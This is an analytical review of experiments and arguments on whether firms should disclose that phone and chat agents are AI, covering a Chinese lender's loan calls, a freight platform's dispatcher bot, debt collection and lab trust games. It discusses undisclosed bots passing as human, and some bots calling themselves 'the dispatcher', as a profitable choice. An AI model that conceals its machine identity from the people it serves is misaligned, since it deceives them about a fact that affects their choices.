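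Disclosure can help her judge the offer. A company that pays human callers has reason to phone only people likely to want a loan, while a company with a cheap bot can phone everybody. "We have selected you for this offer" therefore means less from a bot. She may also want a fee waived and suspect that a bot has no authority to waive it.

People don't seem to avoid everything made by AI. *Creative destruction* (2026) describes an experimental market for games designed by people and by AI. Buyers couldn't tell the two apart: when asked to guess who had designed a game, they gave almost the same probability for AI games (59.3%) as for human ones (58.2%). Telling them who had designed each game didn't change the gap between what they would pay for the two kinds, and they still preferred the AI games when the researchers made it very clear that no human had been involved. However, these buyers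 had just designed games themselves, and a game is much easier to judge than a loan.

On a car-sales platform in Asia, however, shoppers were less likely to buy when a summary of reviews carried an AI label than when the same summary was unlabelled. Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, doubts that this is a general effect.

People often complain about the competence of customer service bots. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent*, reports a poll of 1,001 American adults for Parloa, which sells AI agents. More than half admitted to trying to get around a chatbot, and only 13.6% trusted AI with complex requests. Yet 85% said they would be at least somewhat likely to embrace an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. This suggests that most would accept a good enough bot, though people who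 say so in a poll may still avoid one in practice.

Some of the resistance may remain however good the bots become. Berman (2026), in *Why AI Makes Customer Service Worse*, argues that efficiency is no substitute for human empathy and judgment. A company could test how much of its disclosure penalty comes from doubts about competence by disclosing the bot to every customer and telling a random half how often it had solved problems like theirs. If the penalty were smaller in that half, doubts about competence would explain at least part of it. Whatever remained might reflect a preference for dealing with people, or disbelief in the company's figures.

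If customers penalize disclosed bots because they mistakenly believe bots are incompetent, hiding the bot also helps to preserve that belief. *Machines vs. Humans* found a smaller penalty among customers who had used AI before. People can learn from a good experience that bots are competent only if they know they were talking to one. Each company that hides a good bot keeps its own sales up but leaves customers as suspicious as before of the next disclosed bot.

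### What a company owes its customers

On the third view, the fall in sales is itself a reason to disclose. If customers change their minds on learning that the caller is a machine, the fact matters to them, and a company that conceals it is making the decision for them. Consumer-protection law uses a similar test, based on whether a fact is likely to affect a customer's choice.

The experiments make this argument more precise, because the larger the fall in sales after disclosure, the more of the company's sales depend on customers not knowing they are dealing with a bot. Disclosure puts off some people who would have bought from a hidden bot, but may win over others, perhaps because they like the company's candour. The fall in sales is the first group minus the second, so it may understate how many people disclosure puts off, but can't overstate it. By the lender's figures, at least 80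 in every 100 people who bought from the hidden bot would have declined if it had said it was a bot.

A fact can matter to customers even if disclosing it leaves sales unchanged. Sales would stay the same if five customers in a hundred walked away and five others were won over. Likewise, the average in Schanke and colleagues' trust game could have stayed the same because people changed their minds in opposite directions.

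Critics reply that people react to many facts that don't affect their interests. If a lender found that sales fell whenever callers mentioned their religion, few people would conclude that callers had to mention it. A bot's announcement might also reduce sales because it interrupts the conversation or sounds like a warning. Researchers could test this by giving some customers an equally long announcement about something trivial.

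The religion example is weaker than it looks, because a human caller's claim to privacy and fair treatment outweighs the customer's curiosity, while a company using a bot has mainly its own sales to protect. People can also have an interest in a fact that makes no difference to the product. For example, a butcher who knowingly sells non-kosher meat as kosher wrongs a customer who keeps kosher, even if she can't taste the difference.

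The same example raises a problem for a duty to disclose. Butchers don't have to label meat as non-kosher. Customers look for a certificate, and the law only has to stop butchers from lying. That works because nobody assumes that unlabelled meat is kosher. But many people still assume that a natural-sounding voice on the phone belongs to a person, so a bot that doesn't identify itself can mislead them. If people stop assuming this, the case for requiring every bot to identify itself becomes weaker, and a ban on false claims to be human may be enough.

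Surveys suggest that customers want to know. In an October 2025 survey of 6,000 people that AnswerConnect cites to promote its human service, 86% wanted companies to disclose their use of AI in customer service. Some advocates, such as Elliott (2026) in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, also want every customer to be able to reach a person. The two demands are related because a customer who doesn't realise she is talking to a bot has no reason to ask for a human.

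### Where the views part

| Question | Answer that favours a disclosure law | Answer that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do customers suspect an unannounced caller of being a bot? | Seldom, so companies profit from silence | Usually, so an announcement tells them little |
| Can a company prove that its callers are human? | No, so it can't set itself apart from hidden bots | Yes, so it will advertise them without a law |
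| Would the purchases that disclosure prevents have left customers better off? | No, so disclosure protects them | Yes, so disclosure costs them good trades |
| Does a wish to deal with a person count if a bot would serve just as well? | Yes, as other tastes do | No, the result is what matters |
| Does a company mislead people by saying nothing? | Yes, while most assume that a voice is human | No, so a ban on lying is enough |

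Researchers can answer the questions about suspicion, proof and lost purchases, at least for one market at a time. For example, a study that followed borrowers for a year could show whether those who bought from a hidden bot were better off than those who declined to buy from a disclosed one. If they were, people who judge disclosure by its results would have good reason to oppose a mandate for that kind of call. People who believe customers are entitled to choose whom they deal with would still support the mandate, because the borrowers who dealt with a hidden bot never had that choice.

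## How far sales and responses fall in field experiments

Two field experiments have tested whether disclosure reduces sales, both using phone calls in China. In one, disclosure reduced the lender's loan renewals by 79.7%. In the other, at a freight platform, truck drivers were less likely to respond when the bot disclosed that it was a bot, but they were just as likely to show interest in the load it offered.

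### The lender's loan-renewal calls

In the lender's experiment, more than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to six groups. Proficient workers called one group, inexperienced workers called another, and bots called the other four. The four bot groups differed in whether and when the customer learned that the caller was a machine. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019) lists the four conditions as never, at the beginning of the conversation, after the conversation, and after the customer had bought something.

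Every caller followed a tight script. *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset* (Sisodiya, 2025), an undergraduate assignment that reanalyses the experiment's data, describes a short call offering a promotional renewal that was open for 24 hours. The comparison below sets the undisclosed bot's sales at 100.

| Who called | Renewals (hidden bot = 100) |
|---|---|
| Hidden bot | 100 |
| Proficient workers | About 100 |
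| Inexperienced workers | About 25 |
| Bot disclosed at the start | About 20 |
| Bot disclosed late | Significantly more than when disclosed at the start |

Telling customers that they were dealing with a bot cut its sales from the level of the lender's good staff to no more than that of its inexperienced staff.

The precision of the 79.7% figure depends on how many customers bought. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 1,040 customers. If the hidden bot sold to 20% of its group, it would have made about 208 sales and the disclosed bot about 42, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 85%. If the hidden bot sold to only 2%, the counts would be about 21 and 4, and the range would be 42% to 93%. Both starting rates are invented, but at either one, chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

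### Late disclosure and short calls

One group learned about the bot only after deciding whether to renew. The disclosure couldn't affect that decision, so for sales this group is a second hidden-bot group. The customers who learned after the conversation but before deciding are more informative, because if people simply refused to borrow through a machine, finding out at the end of the call would affect their decisions as much as finding out at the start.

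*Machines vs. Humans* reports that late disclosure reduced the loss in sales, and Sisodiya finds a statistically significant difference between late and early disclosure. One possible explanation is that an early announcement changes how people listen, so they never properly hear the offer. Another is that customers who have spent a minute agreeing with a caller find it awkward to back out. The second explanation reflects much worse on late disclosure, but sales figures don't show which is correct.

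Early disclosure also made the calls much shorter. *Machines vs. Humans* reports that its results hold after checks for hang-ups and for customers who never answered. This suggests that many people heard at least some of the offer before saying no, rather than hanging up at the word "bot". Sisodiya's account is harder to interpret because it reports no significant difference in hang-up rates between the groups but also describes a steep loss of customers in the first few seconds after an early announcement.

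Sisodiya also finds that customers who bought had longer calls, and takes this as a sign that keeping people on the line causes them to buy. But agreeing to a loan takes longer than refusing one, so the decision to buy could easily have lengthened the calls instead, and a lender might gain nothing by prolonging them.

### How far the lender's result travels

The experiment covers one lender and one product. Many of the customers were in their twenties, and none had asked for the call. An unexpected call offering credit with a one-day deadline tends to make people suspect a scam, and learning that the caller is a machine could strengthen that suspicion. A customer who phones a shop about a delivery has no such reason to be wary.

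The bot also predates modern language models, as Tannenbaum points out, and it's not obvious which way this biases the result. A better bot can answer an unexpected question, which may persuade a doubtful customer that it is competent. But it also passes more easily for a human when nobody announces it, so announcing it would surprise more customers and could increase the penalty.

### The truck drivers

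The second experiment took place at YunYou, a Chinese platform that matches loads with truck drivers. Its bot phones a driver, asks whether he still drives a certain route, describes a load and asks whether he can take it. In the sample calls, drivers who ask about the price are told that someone will discuss it later, so saying yes commits a driver to very little.

The researchers randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to six versions of the bot. One was the plain hidden bot, and another was the same bot with an announcement. Three others stayed hidden but used interjections such as "super", filler words such as "that, uh", or both. The last used both and announced itself. Xu, Dai and Yan give the full results for 10,703 drivers in their *Online Appendix to “Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design”*. The percentages below add each version's estimated effect to the level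 for the plain hidden bot.

| Version of the bot | Responded | Showed intention to take the order |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, plain | 85.0% | 35.4% |
| Disclosed, plain | 73.9% | 36.2% |
| Hidden, interjections | 90.6% | 45.5% |
| Hidden, filler words | 92.3% | 55.1% |
| Hidden, both | 92.3% | 48.7% |
| Disclosed, both | 86.8% | 50.4% |

Disclosure reduced responses to the plain bot by 11.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about two points. The abstract of *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* describes this as a reduction of around 11%, but it is a 13% reduction relative to the starting rate of 85%. Drivers could hear the disclosure only after picking up the phone, so the lost responses must come from drivers who answered and then didn't engage with the bot.

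Yet disclosure had no detectable effect on the share of all drivers in the sample, including those who didn't respond, who were willing to take the order. The estimated effect is a rise of 0.8 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 4. The announcement therefore seems to have mainly put off drivers who would have turned down the load anyway. Among drivers who did respond, the share interested rose from about 42% to 49%, although the total number interested did not detectably change.

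The loss therefore matters much less to the platform than the fall in responses suggests. Xu and colleagues note that YunYou usually offers each order to about ten drivers. Ten calls by the plain hidden bot would get 8.5 responses, and the disclosed bot would need 11.5 calls to get as many. One or two extra automated calls per order would make up the difference, and the platform may not even need those if the number of willing drivers hasn't changed.

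YunYou could still lose some information when drivers won't talk to the bot. In one sample call, a driver who couldn't take the load told the bot where he was, where he was heading and when he would arrive. A dispatcher could use this to offer him a load for the return trip.

### What the filler words did

The bot that disclosed itself and used human-like cues got slightly more responses than the bot that did neither, 86.8% against 85.0%, though the difference is within the margin of error. It did much better on intention, at 50.4% against 35.4%. A company that now runs an undisclosed bot without human-like cues could apparently disclose it and add those cues without doing worse on either measure.

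The company still has an incentive to hide the bot, because it could add the filler words without disclosing that the bot is an AI. The fairer comparison is between the two bots that used both kinds of cue. The hidden one got responses from 92.3% of drivers and the disclosed one from 86.8%, a fall of 5.5 points, or 6%. The human-like cues roughly halved the penalty for disclosure. Again, there was no sign that disclosure reduced intention, since the disclosed bot's rate was slightly higher. If YunYou cares mainly about finding willing drivers, it has no clear reason to hide either bot.

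Filler words such as "um" raised intention by 19.7 points on their own but by only 13.3 points when combined with interjections such as "super!", a statistically significant difference. Perhaps filler words make a dispatcher sound natural, but adding interjections makes the speech seem forced.

YunYou later put the human-like cues into regular use, and Xu and colleagues compared calls to 572 drivers before and after the change. Responses rose by 6.8 points and intention by 12.4. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because other things also changed. Between July and November 2022, the number of registered drivers grew from 287,282 to 395,484, while monthly orders fell from 10,289 to 7,450. With more competition for fewer loads, drivers might have become keener to accept one regardless of how the bot sounded. The follow-up also tested only the cues, so it provides no evidence about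 disclosure.

### Did the drivers understand the announcement?

The disclosed bot first said, "I am an AI customer service from YunYou Logistics." After the driver replied, it said, "I am the dispatcher from YunYou Logistics." A driver could reasonably have thought he had been transferred from an automated greeting to a human dispatcher. The Chinese term in the first message, 智能客服, literally means "intelligent customer service", which is also less blunt than "robot".

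If many drivers misunderstood, the experiment underestimates the effect of a clear announcement. All six versions called themselves "the dispatcher", so the bots that didn't disclose they were machines also used a job title that normally belongs to a person.

Some drivers may have recognised the bot without being told. Xu and colleagues adjust their results for how often the platform had called each driver before, and find that drivers with more past calls were slightly less likely to respond. Those who had heard the same lines several times may well have realised that the caller was software, which would also make the measured penalty too small.

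### Why the two estimates differ so much

The lender's 79.7% is a fall in purchases and the freight platform's 13% is a fall in responses, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The freight outcome closest to a purchase is the intention to take the order, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than about 7% in that outcome. On the most comparable outcomes, the gap between the experiments is therefore wider than the sixfold difference between the headline figures.

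Ambiguous wording can explain part of this gap but probably not all of it. The announcement was clear enough that about one in eight of the drivers who would otherwise have responded did not. If it had also made most of the remaining drivers unwilling to accept a load, that effect would have shown up in the experiment.

A more likely reason is that the drivers wanted what the bot was offering. A truck driver with an empty vehicle earns nothing until he gets a load, and he may not mind much whether a person or a program offers it. The lender was trying to create demand, and its customers could turn down the renewal and carry on as before. Call lengths fit this explanation. The lender's customers ended their calls sooner when they knew about the bot, while the announcement had no detectable effect on the length of the drivers' calls.

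The borrower was also making a bigger commitment, taking on debt partly on the caller's word. The driver was only agreeing to hear from someone about the price, and could still have refused the load if the bot had described it badly. A company that uses a bot to find interested people and then passes them to an employee may therefore face a much smaller penalty from disclosure than one that has the bot close the sale.

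The experiments also used different bots, involved different people and took place in different years, and the drivers had an ongoing relationship with the platform. With only two experiments and at least five differences between them, nobody can say how much each difference contributed. A lender could learn a good deal by running both kinds of call itself, with one bot trying to complete a renewal and another only asking whether the customer would like an adviser to ring back.

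### Whether bots match people in the first place

Hiding a bot is attractive partly because the lender's bot performed as well as proficient workers. Choi and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether bots can do that, at another Chinese consumer lender that used both human and AI callers to collect late payments.

Nobody seems to have told these borrowers that the caller was an AI. In the sample scripts, it asks for the borrower by name, identifies the lender, says how much is overdue and asks for repayment within two hours. But most borrowers probably knew it was a bot, because it spoke in a synthetic voice that Choi and colleagues describe as "easily recognized as not human".

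Each month the lender took a random tenth of newly late debts above 300 yuan (about $42). AI callers handled half of them from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and human callers took over after that. Human callers handled the other half throughout. The analysis covers 147,424 cases in which the borrower was late for the second time. The table gives the share of the overdue amount that the lender had collected, after a small discount for late payment.

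| Days after due date | AI first, then human | Human throughout | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 26.8% | 8.8 |
| 5 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 12.1 |
| 10 | 61.2% | 63.5% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 73.4% | 74.1% | 0.8 |
| 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 0.7 |

When human callers took over from the AI, they made up most of the shortfall in collections within days. The shortfall stayed larger when they didn't take over. The lender left debts of 300 yuan or less with the AI more or less permanently, so Choi and colleagues could compare debts just below that threshold with debts just above it. After 30 days, the lender had collected 73.3% of the overdue amount on debts just below the threshold and 82.4% on those just above. After a year, the gap was still almost five percentage points.

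### Why the debt-collection bot did worse

Borrowers were about as likely to hang up on the AI in the first ten seconds as on a human caller. But on the first call that a borrower answered, conversations with the AI lasted 28 seconds on average, compared with 47 seconds for human callers. The AI got a promise to repay from 44% of borrowers, compared with 65% for human callers.

Borrowers who promised the AI they would pay were also less likely to pay that day. Of these borrowers, 34% paid something the same day, compared with 54% of those who promised a person. The true difference is probably larger, because borrowers could promise a human caller that they would pay by the end of the following day, which should have made same-day payment less common in that group.

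In Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot* (2020), Luo said of his own experiment that sales can fall by nearly 80% if a customer "realizes it's just a robot on the line" or if someone discloses it, but the experiment tested only disclosure. With the debt-collection bot, people could hear for themselves that the caller was a machine, and the AI still collected about two-thirds as much as human callers on the first day. Repaying a debt is very different from taking out a loan, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't support the idea that recognition alone is as damaging as disclosure was at the lender.

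As with Meta's test calls, part of the debt-collection gap probably reflects the AI's limited ability. About 22% of its calls ended after a long silence. It had a few fixed kinds of reply, and if a borrower shouted or complained about the calls, it could only move on to its closing lines. An upgrade in the autumn of 2021 raised the amount collected in the first five days by about three points, which suggests that skill was part of the problem. The human callers also rang more often, 6.1 times a day against the AI's 4.8. Choi and colleagues used differences between human callers to estimate the effect of spacing calls further apart, and found that it accounted for only 1.7 of the 8.8 points lost on the first day.

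The lasting damage is harder to attribute to skill. Borrowers whom the AI called first were more likely to miss their next monthly payment (62.7% against 60.4%), and a small gap remained a year later. To see whether any weak first call would do this, Choi and colleagues looked at borrowers first called at a weekend or by a junior employee. Those calls also collected less at first, but the difference soon disappeared. This hints that people resent being chased by a machine in particular. However, even the weak human callers were much better than the AI, so an equally ineffective person might have done the same harm.

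Even after subtracting salaries, the AI was less cost-effective than human callers on larger debts and equally cost-effective on smaller ones. That calculation excludes the costs of recruiting and training staff and of developing the software. This lender would therefore have little reason to hide a bot when collecting larger debts. The sales bot may match proficient workers only on short, scripted calls about an offer that some customers already want.

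### How few experiments there are

The direct field evidence on identity disclosure comes mostly from the experiments at the lender and the freight platform. Neither appears to have a published replication at another company. Sisodiya's assignment uses the original data, so it can check the lender's figures but can't show whether other borrowers would react the same way. Both bots followed scripts in their phone calls, and no published field experiment seems to compare a disclosed and a hidden voice bot running on a current language model.

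Most newer trials don't measure how disclosing a bot affects sales or responses. Tannenbaum's trial on 100 websites disclosed every bot, so it had no undisclosed bots for comparison. He also cites an experiment in which an AI chatbot raised sales on a cross-border retail platform by 16.3%, but that was compared with no service at all. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads*, by He, Huang and Meng, reports a field experiment on social media with ads written by people, by ChatGPT and by both together, each with and without a note saying who wrote it. Disclosing ChatGPT's involvement had a positive effect in that experiment, but the disclosure was a label on the ad rather than a bot announcing itself.

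If disclosure reduces sales only modestly, a new experiment would need to be larger than the lender's to detect the effect. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in conversion from 20% to 17.4%, a company would need to call about 3,500 customers with the hidden bot and another 3,500 with the disclosed one. With about 1,040 customers in each group, it could reliably detect only a fall of roughly a quarter or more. A large call centre could make 7,000 calls in days, so some companies may well already know how much disclosure reduces their sales. They have little reason to publish the result, particularly if the reduction is large and they have chosen to hide the bot.

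## What disclosure does to trust, satisfaction and cooperation, and why

Controlled experiments often find that disclosure lowers trust and cooperation, but some find no effect, and in one situation disclosure raised trust. In these experiments, researchers can ask people what they think of a bot. They can also mislead people about whether their partner is a machine, which separates the effect of that belief from the effect of the machine's behavior.

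### Cooperation

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people in the United States and Canada play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, players could cooperate, or defect in the hope of gaining at their partner's expense. Half played with another person and half with a bot running a learning algorithm. The researchers told some players the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told others the opposite.

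Players who believed they faced a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less often, and there was no sign that it mattered whether the partner really was a bot. When players took the bot for a person, it got more cooperation than real people did, but disclosure eliminated this advantage. The advantage arose mainly because cooperation between people declined over the rounds, while the bot kept its partners cooperating.

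In the first round, the gap was small and could have been chance. In the second, the odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times as high among players who thought their partner was human as among those who thought it was a bot, after adjusting for the partner's first-round choice. Later rounds are harder to interpret because the bot adapted to its partner. When a player defected, the bot lowered the payoff it aimed for and became less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Players defected more against disclosed bots, so those bots probably became worse partners over the 50 rounds. Some of the ten-point gap may therefore be a reaction to the bot's behavior, although players' beliefs about their partner started this process.

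The players couldn't talk to each other, whereas a sales bot's work is mostly conversation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a similar game against either a chatbot running GPT-5.2 or another person. Without conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the first round raised that to 84%. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated with the AI in 85% of rounds, about eight percentage points more than with a person, a borderline statistically significant difference.

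Anwar and Georgalos conclude that there is no penalty for being a machine once people can talk to it. But their experiment doesn't show that conversation removed a penalty, because nobody in it played against a person without chatting. It also didn't test a hidden AI. The AI opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, and a hidden AI that behaved as well might have done better still.

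Other recent experiments with language models do find a penalty, including one led by Fabian Dvorak at the University of Konstanz and reported in PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026). By contrast, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that people's cooperation depended on how their group behaved, not on whether their partners were labelled human or AI.

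### Trust in a bot that succeeds or fails

Mozafari and colleagues asked 201 people to imagine moving house and telling their energy supplier the new address by online chat. Participants read screenshots of a conversation with an agent called Leon, who completed the request. Half then learned that Leon was a chatbot. For some participants, the request was critical because they would have paid a much higher rate if it had failed.

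Disclosure lowered trust in Leon by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale (0.6 standard deviations) when the request was critical, and by a negligible 0.07 points when it was routine. If one person were picked at random from each of the two critical-request groups, the one who hadn't been told would trust Leon more about two times in three, compared with one in two if disclosure had no effect.

A second experiment, with 197 people, used the routine request and varied whether Leon could handle it. Disclosure made no difference to trust when he succeeded, but raised it by 0.51 points when he failed. Failure itself lowered trust by about two and a half points, so disclosure offset only a small part of the loss.

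The evidence that these conditions matter is weaker than it looks. A fall that is significant for critical requests and not for routine ones doesn't prove that the two differ. When Mozafari and colleagues tested the difference directly, it fell short of the usual 5% threshold in both experiments (*p* = 0.085 for critical against routine requests and 0.104 for failure against success). Many participants could also tell that Leon was a chatbot. Those who received no disclosure in the first experiment gave him an average of 3.0 on a scale from 1 (a chatbot) to 7 (a human). Disclosure might have had a larger effect if Leon had seemed more human.

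The link to keeping customers is less direct. For critical requests, the loss of trust was associated with a fall of about 0.27 points in people's stated intention to stay with the supplier. The researchers assigned disclosure at random but couldn't assign trust, so people who trust a company more may be inclined to stay with it for other reasons.

### Trust in the company behind the bot

Participants in *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* (De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues, 2025) ordered a pizza from a working chatbot, which is a much better test than reading screenshots of one. The bot led them through the menu with buttons, took an address and a delivery time, and made no mistakes. The researchers then measured trust in the company rather than in the bot.

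In the first experiment, with 160 people, half the participants got a greeting that included the words "I am a chatbot". In the second, with 231, the bot was either impersonal or sociable, and the sociable version used emojis, animated pictures and informal language. In the third, with 214, the disclosure came either on a page before the chat or during it. The table compares the trust ratings with those from the energy supplier, all on seven-point scales.

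| Situation | Hidden bot | Disclosed bot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy supplier, routine request solved | 6.33 | 6.26 | −0.07 |
| Energy supplier, critical request solved | 6.56 | 6.10 | −0.46 |
| Energy supplier, routine request solved (second experiment) | 6.28 | 6.27 | −0.01 |
| Energy supplier, routine request not solved | 3.55 | 4.06 | +0.51 |
| Pizza, first experiment | 5.26 | 4.81 | −0.45 |
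| Pizza, impersonal bot | 5.35 | 4.23 | −1.12 |
| Pizza, sociable bot | 5.03 | 5.23 | +0.20 |
| Pizza, disclosed before the chat | 5.26 | 5.25 | −0.01 |
| Pizza, disclosed during the chat | 5.26 | 3.82 | −1.44 |

The largest falls are about one standard deviation, which is a large effect for a disclosure of a few words. But the third experiment changed more than the timing. The page before the chat described "a chatbot supported by artificial intelligence". During the chat, the bot called itself "a programmed textbot" and later thanked customers for ordering with "the chatbot Pizzabot". People may have disliked the cruder description or the repetition rather than the timing.

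Many participants may also have learned nothing from the disclosure. A bot that works through menu buttons is easy to recognise, and the researchers asked participants only whether they had noticed a disclosure, not whether they had believed they were talking to a person. De Cicco and colleagues write that trust fell even among people who already knew it was a bot, and they describe the disclosure as a reminder. If so, part of the fall comes from mentioning the bot, and a company could lose trust by disclosing a bot that its customers had already recognised.

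Lower trust did not reliably mean less willingness to buy. In the first experiment, purchase intention was 5.17 with the hidden bot and 5.06 with the disclosed one, a difference well within chance. There was no clear fall in the second experiment either. Purchase intention fell sharply, from 5.32 to 3.94, only with the disclosure during the chat in the third experiment. De Cicco and colleagues report an indirect loss of purchase intention through trust in all three experiments, but a company would care about the total effect. Over 90% of participants in the first two experiments knew that the delivery service was fictitious, and their average age was about 22.

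Schanke and colleagues found no penalty for disclosure when people had to act on their trust. They caution that the rough synthetic voices in their trust game may have revealed the bot to players who had not been told about it. But nearly two-thirds of those players heard no voice, except on their own phone call to enrol, and most of this group received no message either, so they had little from which to recognise a bot. This makes the absence of a penalty harder to dismiss than the researchers' caveat suggests.

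### Robots compared with people

Much more research compares machines with human staff. *The Robot–Human Paradox* (Santini, Lim and colleagues, 2025) combined 62 experiments with 19,668 participants. The results below are in standard deviations, and a negative figure means that customers responded less well to the robot.

| Outcome | Average difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.05 |
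| Intention, such as to buy or return | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.05 |
| Positive emotion | −0.35 | −0.66 to −0.04 |

These figures don't measure the disclosure penalty, because Santini and colleagues included only experiments that compared service by a robot with service by a human. As with Meta's test calls, the gap may partly reflect the machine's skill and manner. The comparison can also miss a penalty. A disclosed bot might do as well as the staff when an undisclosed one would have done better, as happened in the cooperation game.

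Some of the pooled experiments may come closer to measuring the effect of disclosure. If two written scenarios describe exactly the same service and differ only in the word "robot" or "employee", the employee version resembles a hidden bot that everyone takes for a person. The averages mix these experiments with the rest. They also hide large disagreements, since 90% to 96% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance.

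### Satisfaction

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something, while satisfaction is a judgment of the service received. A customer may be satisfied with how a bot changed their address and still not want it to handle a disputed bill. Evidence that disclosure lowers trust therefore doesn't show that it lowers satisfaction.

There is little direct evidence about satisfaction, which neither the energy experiments nor the pizza experiments measured. The closest measure is the pizza customers' attitude to the company, which included how "pleasant" they found it. Disclosure lowered their attitude score from 5.35 to 4.35 in the first experiment, a bigger fall than in trust. But this score measured their view of the company, and someone can enjoy an easy order and still think less of the firm that automated it.

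By contrast, *Chatbots in Disguise*, a study of emotion and strategic behaviour in customer service, found that satisfaction was lowest in the group that received no disclosure. People in that group reported less negative emotion than others but expressed more of it, perhaps because they thought showing displeasure might get them a better deal from a human. Mozafari and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Skjuve and others, who expected an undisclosed bot to make people uneasy but found no significant evidence that people thought it less pleasant.

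So the near-zero average for satisfaction in the robot experiments shouldn't reassure a company deciding whether to disclose. It suggests that customers can be about as satisfied with a machine as with a person, but very few experiments have tested whether they would have been happier not knowing it was a machine.

### Do customers expect less knowledge?

If people trust a disclosed bot less because they think it knows less, disclosure should lower their ratings of its competence, and the penalty should be largest where mistakes are costly. Both happened at the energy supplier, where disclosure cut ratings of Leon's competence by 0.58 points for critical requests, more than it cut any other part of trust. The robot experiments also fit this explanation, with an average gap in intention of 0.32 standard deviations for complex tasks and 0.06 for simple ones.

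However, participants gave Leon these lower ratings after he had solved the problem. They were rating whether he had the skills and information to handle that request, and they had all just seen that he did, so reasonable doubt about what a bot might do next can't explain the lower ratings. People seem to have lowered their opinion of a finished job when they learned that a bot had done it.

The pizza results are even harder to explain by doubts about competence. Taking an order from a menu requires almost no knowledge, and the bot did it perfectly, yet trust in the company fell. Such doubts probably account for some of the penalty on loans and other consequential purchases, but not for a general reluctance to deal with bots.

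### Do customers expect less empathy?

This explanation is that people think a machine won't care about them. If so, disclosure should lower ratings of goodwill, and it should do less damage when the bot is warmer. For critical requests, disclosure lowered ratings of Leon's benevolence by 0.33 points. Disclosure didn't reduce trust in the sociable pizza bot but greatly reduced trust in the impersonal one. Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment by Yin and others in which a reply that made people feel heard did so less once they knew an AI had written it.

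When Leon couldn't help, disclosure raised ratings of his benevolence by 0.81 points and of his integrity by 0.82, and left ratings of his competence unchanged. If people simply assumed that bots don't care, disclosure should have made them think worse of him. Mozafari and colleagues suggest that disclosure explains the failure and works like an apology. People may also see an employee who doesn't solve a simple problem as lazy or obstructive, but a chatbot as merely limited.

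The benevolence questions also asked whether Leon was receptive and made an effort, which isn't the same as whether he understood how the customer felt. The sociable pizza bot differed from the impersonal one in several ways, so it may have kept people's trust by being more entertaining rather than by seeming to care.

### Do people feel they owe a machine less?

A customer may stay on the line because hanging up on a person is rude, and a player may return a favour because exploiting someone feels wrong. If people don't feel these obligations towards machines, disclosure should matter most when they can gain by ignoring the other side, and least when they only have to decide whether to rely on the machine.

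That matches the contrast between the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where players could exploit their partner, believing it was a bot made them cooperate less. In Schanke and colleagues' game, players could rely on the partner or decline, but couldn't cheat it, and disclosure made no difference. Anwar and Georgalos describe further support from a 2021 study by Karpus and others. People in that study expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, so low expectations can't explain why they cooperated with it less. They also felt less guilty about exploiting it.

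The truck drivers' behavior is also consistent with this. Disclosure made them less likely to respond but no less likely to want the load. Perhaps some drivers who did not want a load would have answered a human dispatcher out of politeness but felt free to ignore a machine. If so, a company that discloses receives fewer polite replies but does not lose business.

The high cooperation with GPT-5.2 may not count against this explanation, because selfish players had good reason to cooperate in that game. Two players who cooperated earned 30 points each per round, two who defected earned 17 each, and a player who defected alone earned 37. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Against a partner that cooperates until the player defects and then always defects, steady cooperation earns 150 points on average. Defecting from the start earns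 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later round, or 105 on average. The AI punished defection for longer than people did, so players might have cooperated without feeling that they owed it anything.

A lack of obligation can't explain the trust ratings, though. Nobody gains anything by giving a chatbot a low score on a questionnaire.

### Are customers biased against non-humans?

De Cicco and colleagues propose that some people regard machines as inferior whatever they do, a prejudice they call speciesism. If so, disclosure should make people respond less favorably even when the service is flawless, mainly among those who hold the prejudice. In their third experiment, disclosing during the chat rather than beforehand reduced trust only among people who scored above the middle of the speciesism scale.

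But the scale doesn't isolate prejudice. Its nine statements include "I do not think non-human agents are clever", and others say that such agents can't take account of a customer's unique characteristics, or that the respondent prefers dealing with humans. Someone who has used many bad chatbots could agree with all of these without thinking machines are inferior by nature. The scale therefore overlaps heavily with doubts about the agents' knowledge and empathy. Participants also seem to have answered it after the chat, so an irritating bot could have raised their scores.

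Disclosure before the chat had no effect on average trust, although a prejudice against machines should operate whenever people learn that they are dealing with one. De Cicco and colleagues argue that a reminder during the conversation activates the prejudice, while an early notice doesn't. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to distinguish from a dislike of interruptions.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues have better evidence that the resistance is hard to overcome. They told 190 additional players that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat the bot like a human. These players cooperated no more than those told only that their partner was a bot. The advice was a single sentence from strangers, and players may not have believed it. Still, a company probably can't remove the penalty just by assuring customers that its bot is as good as a person.

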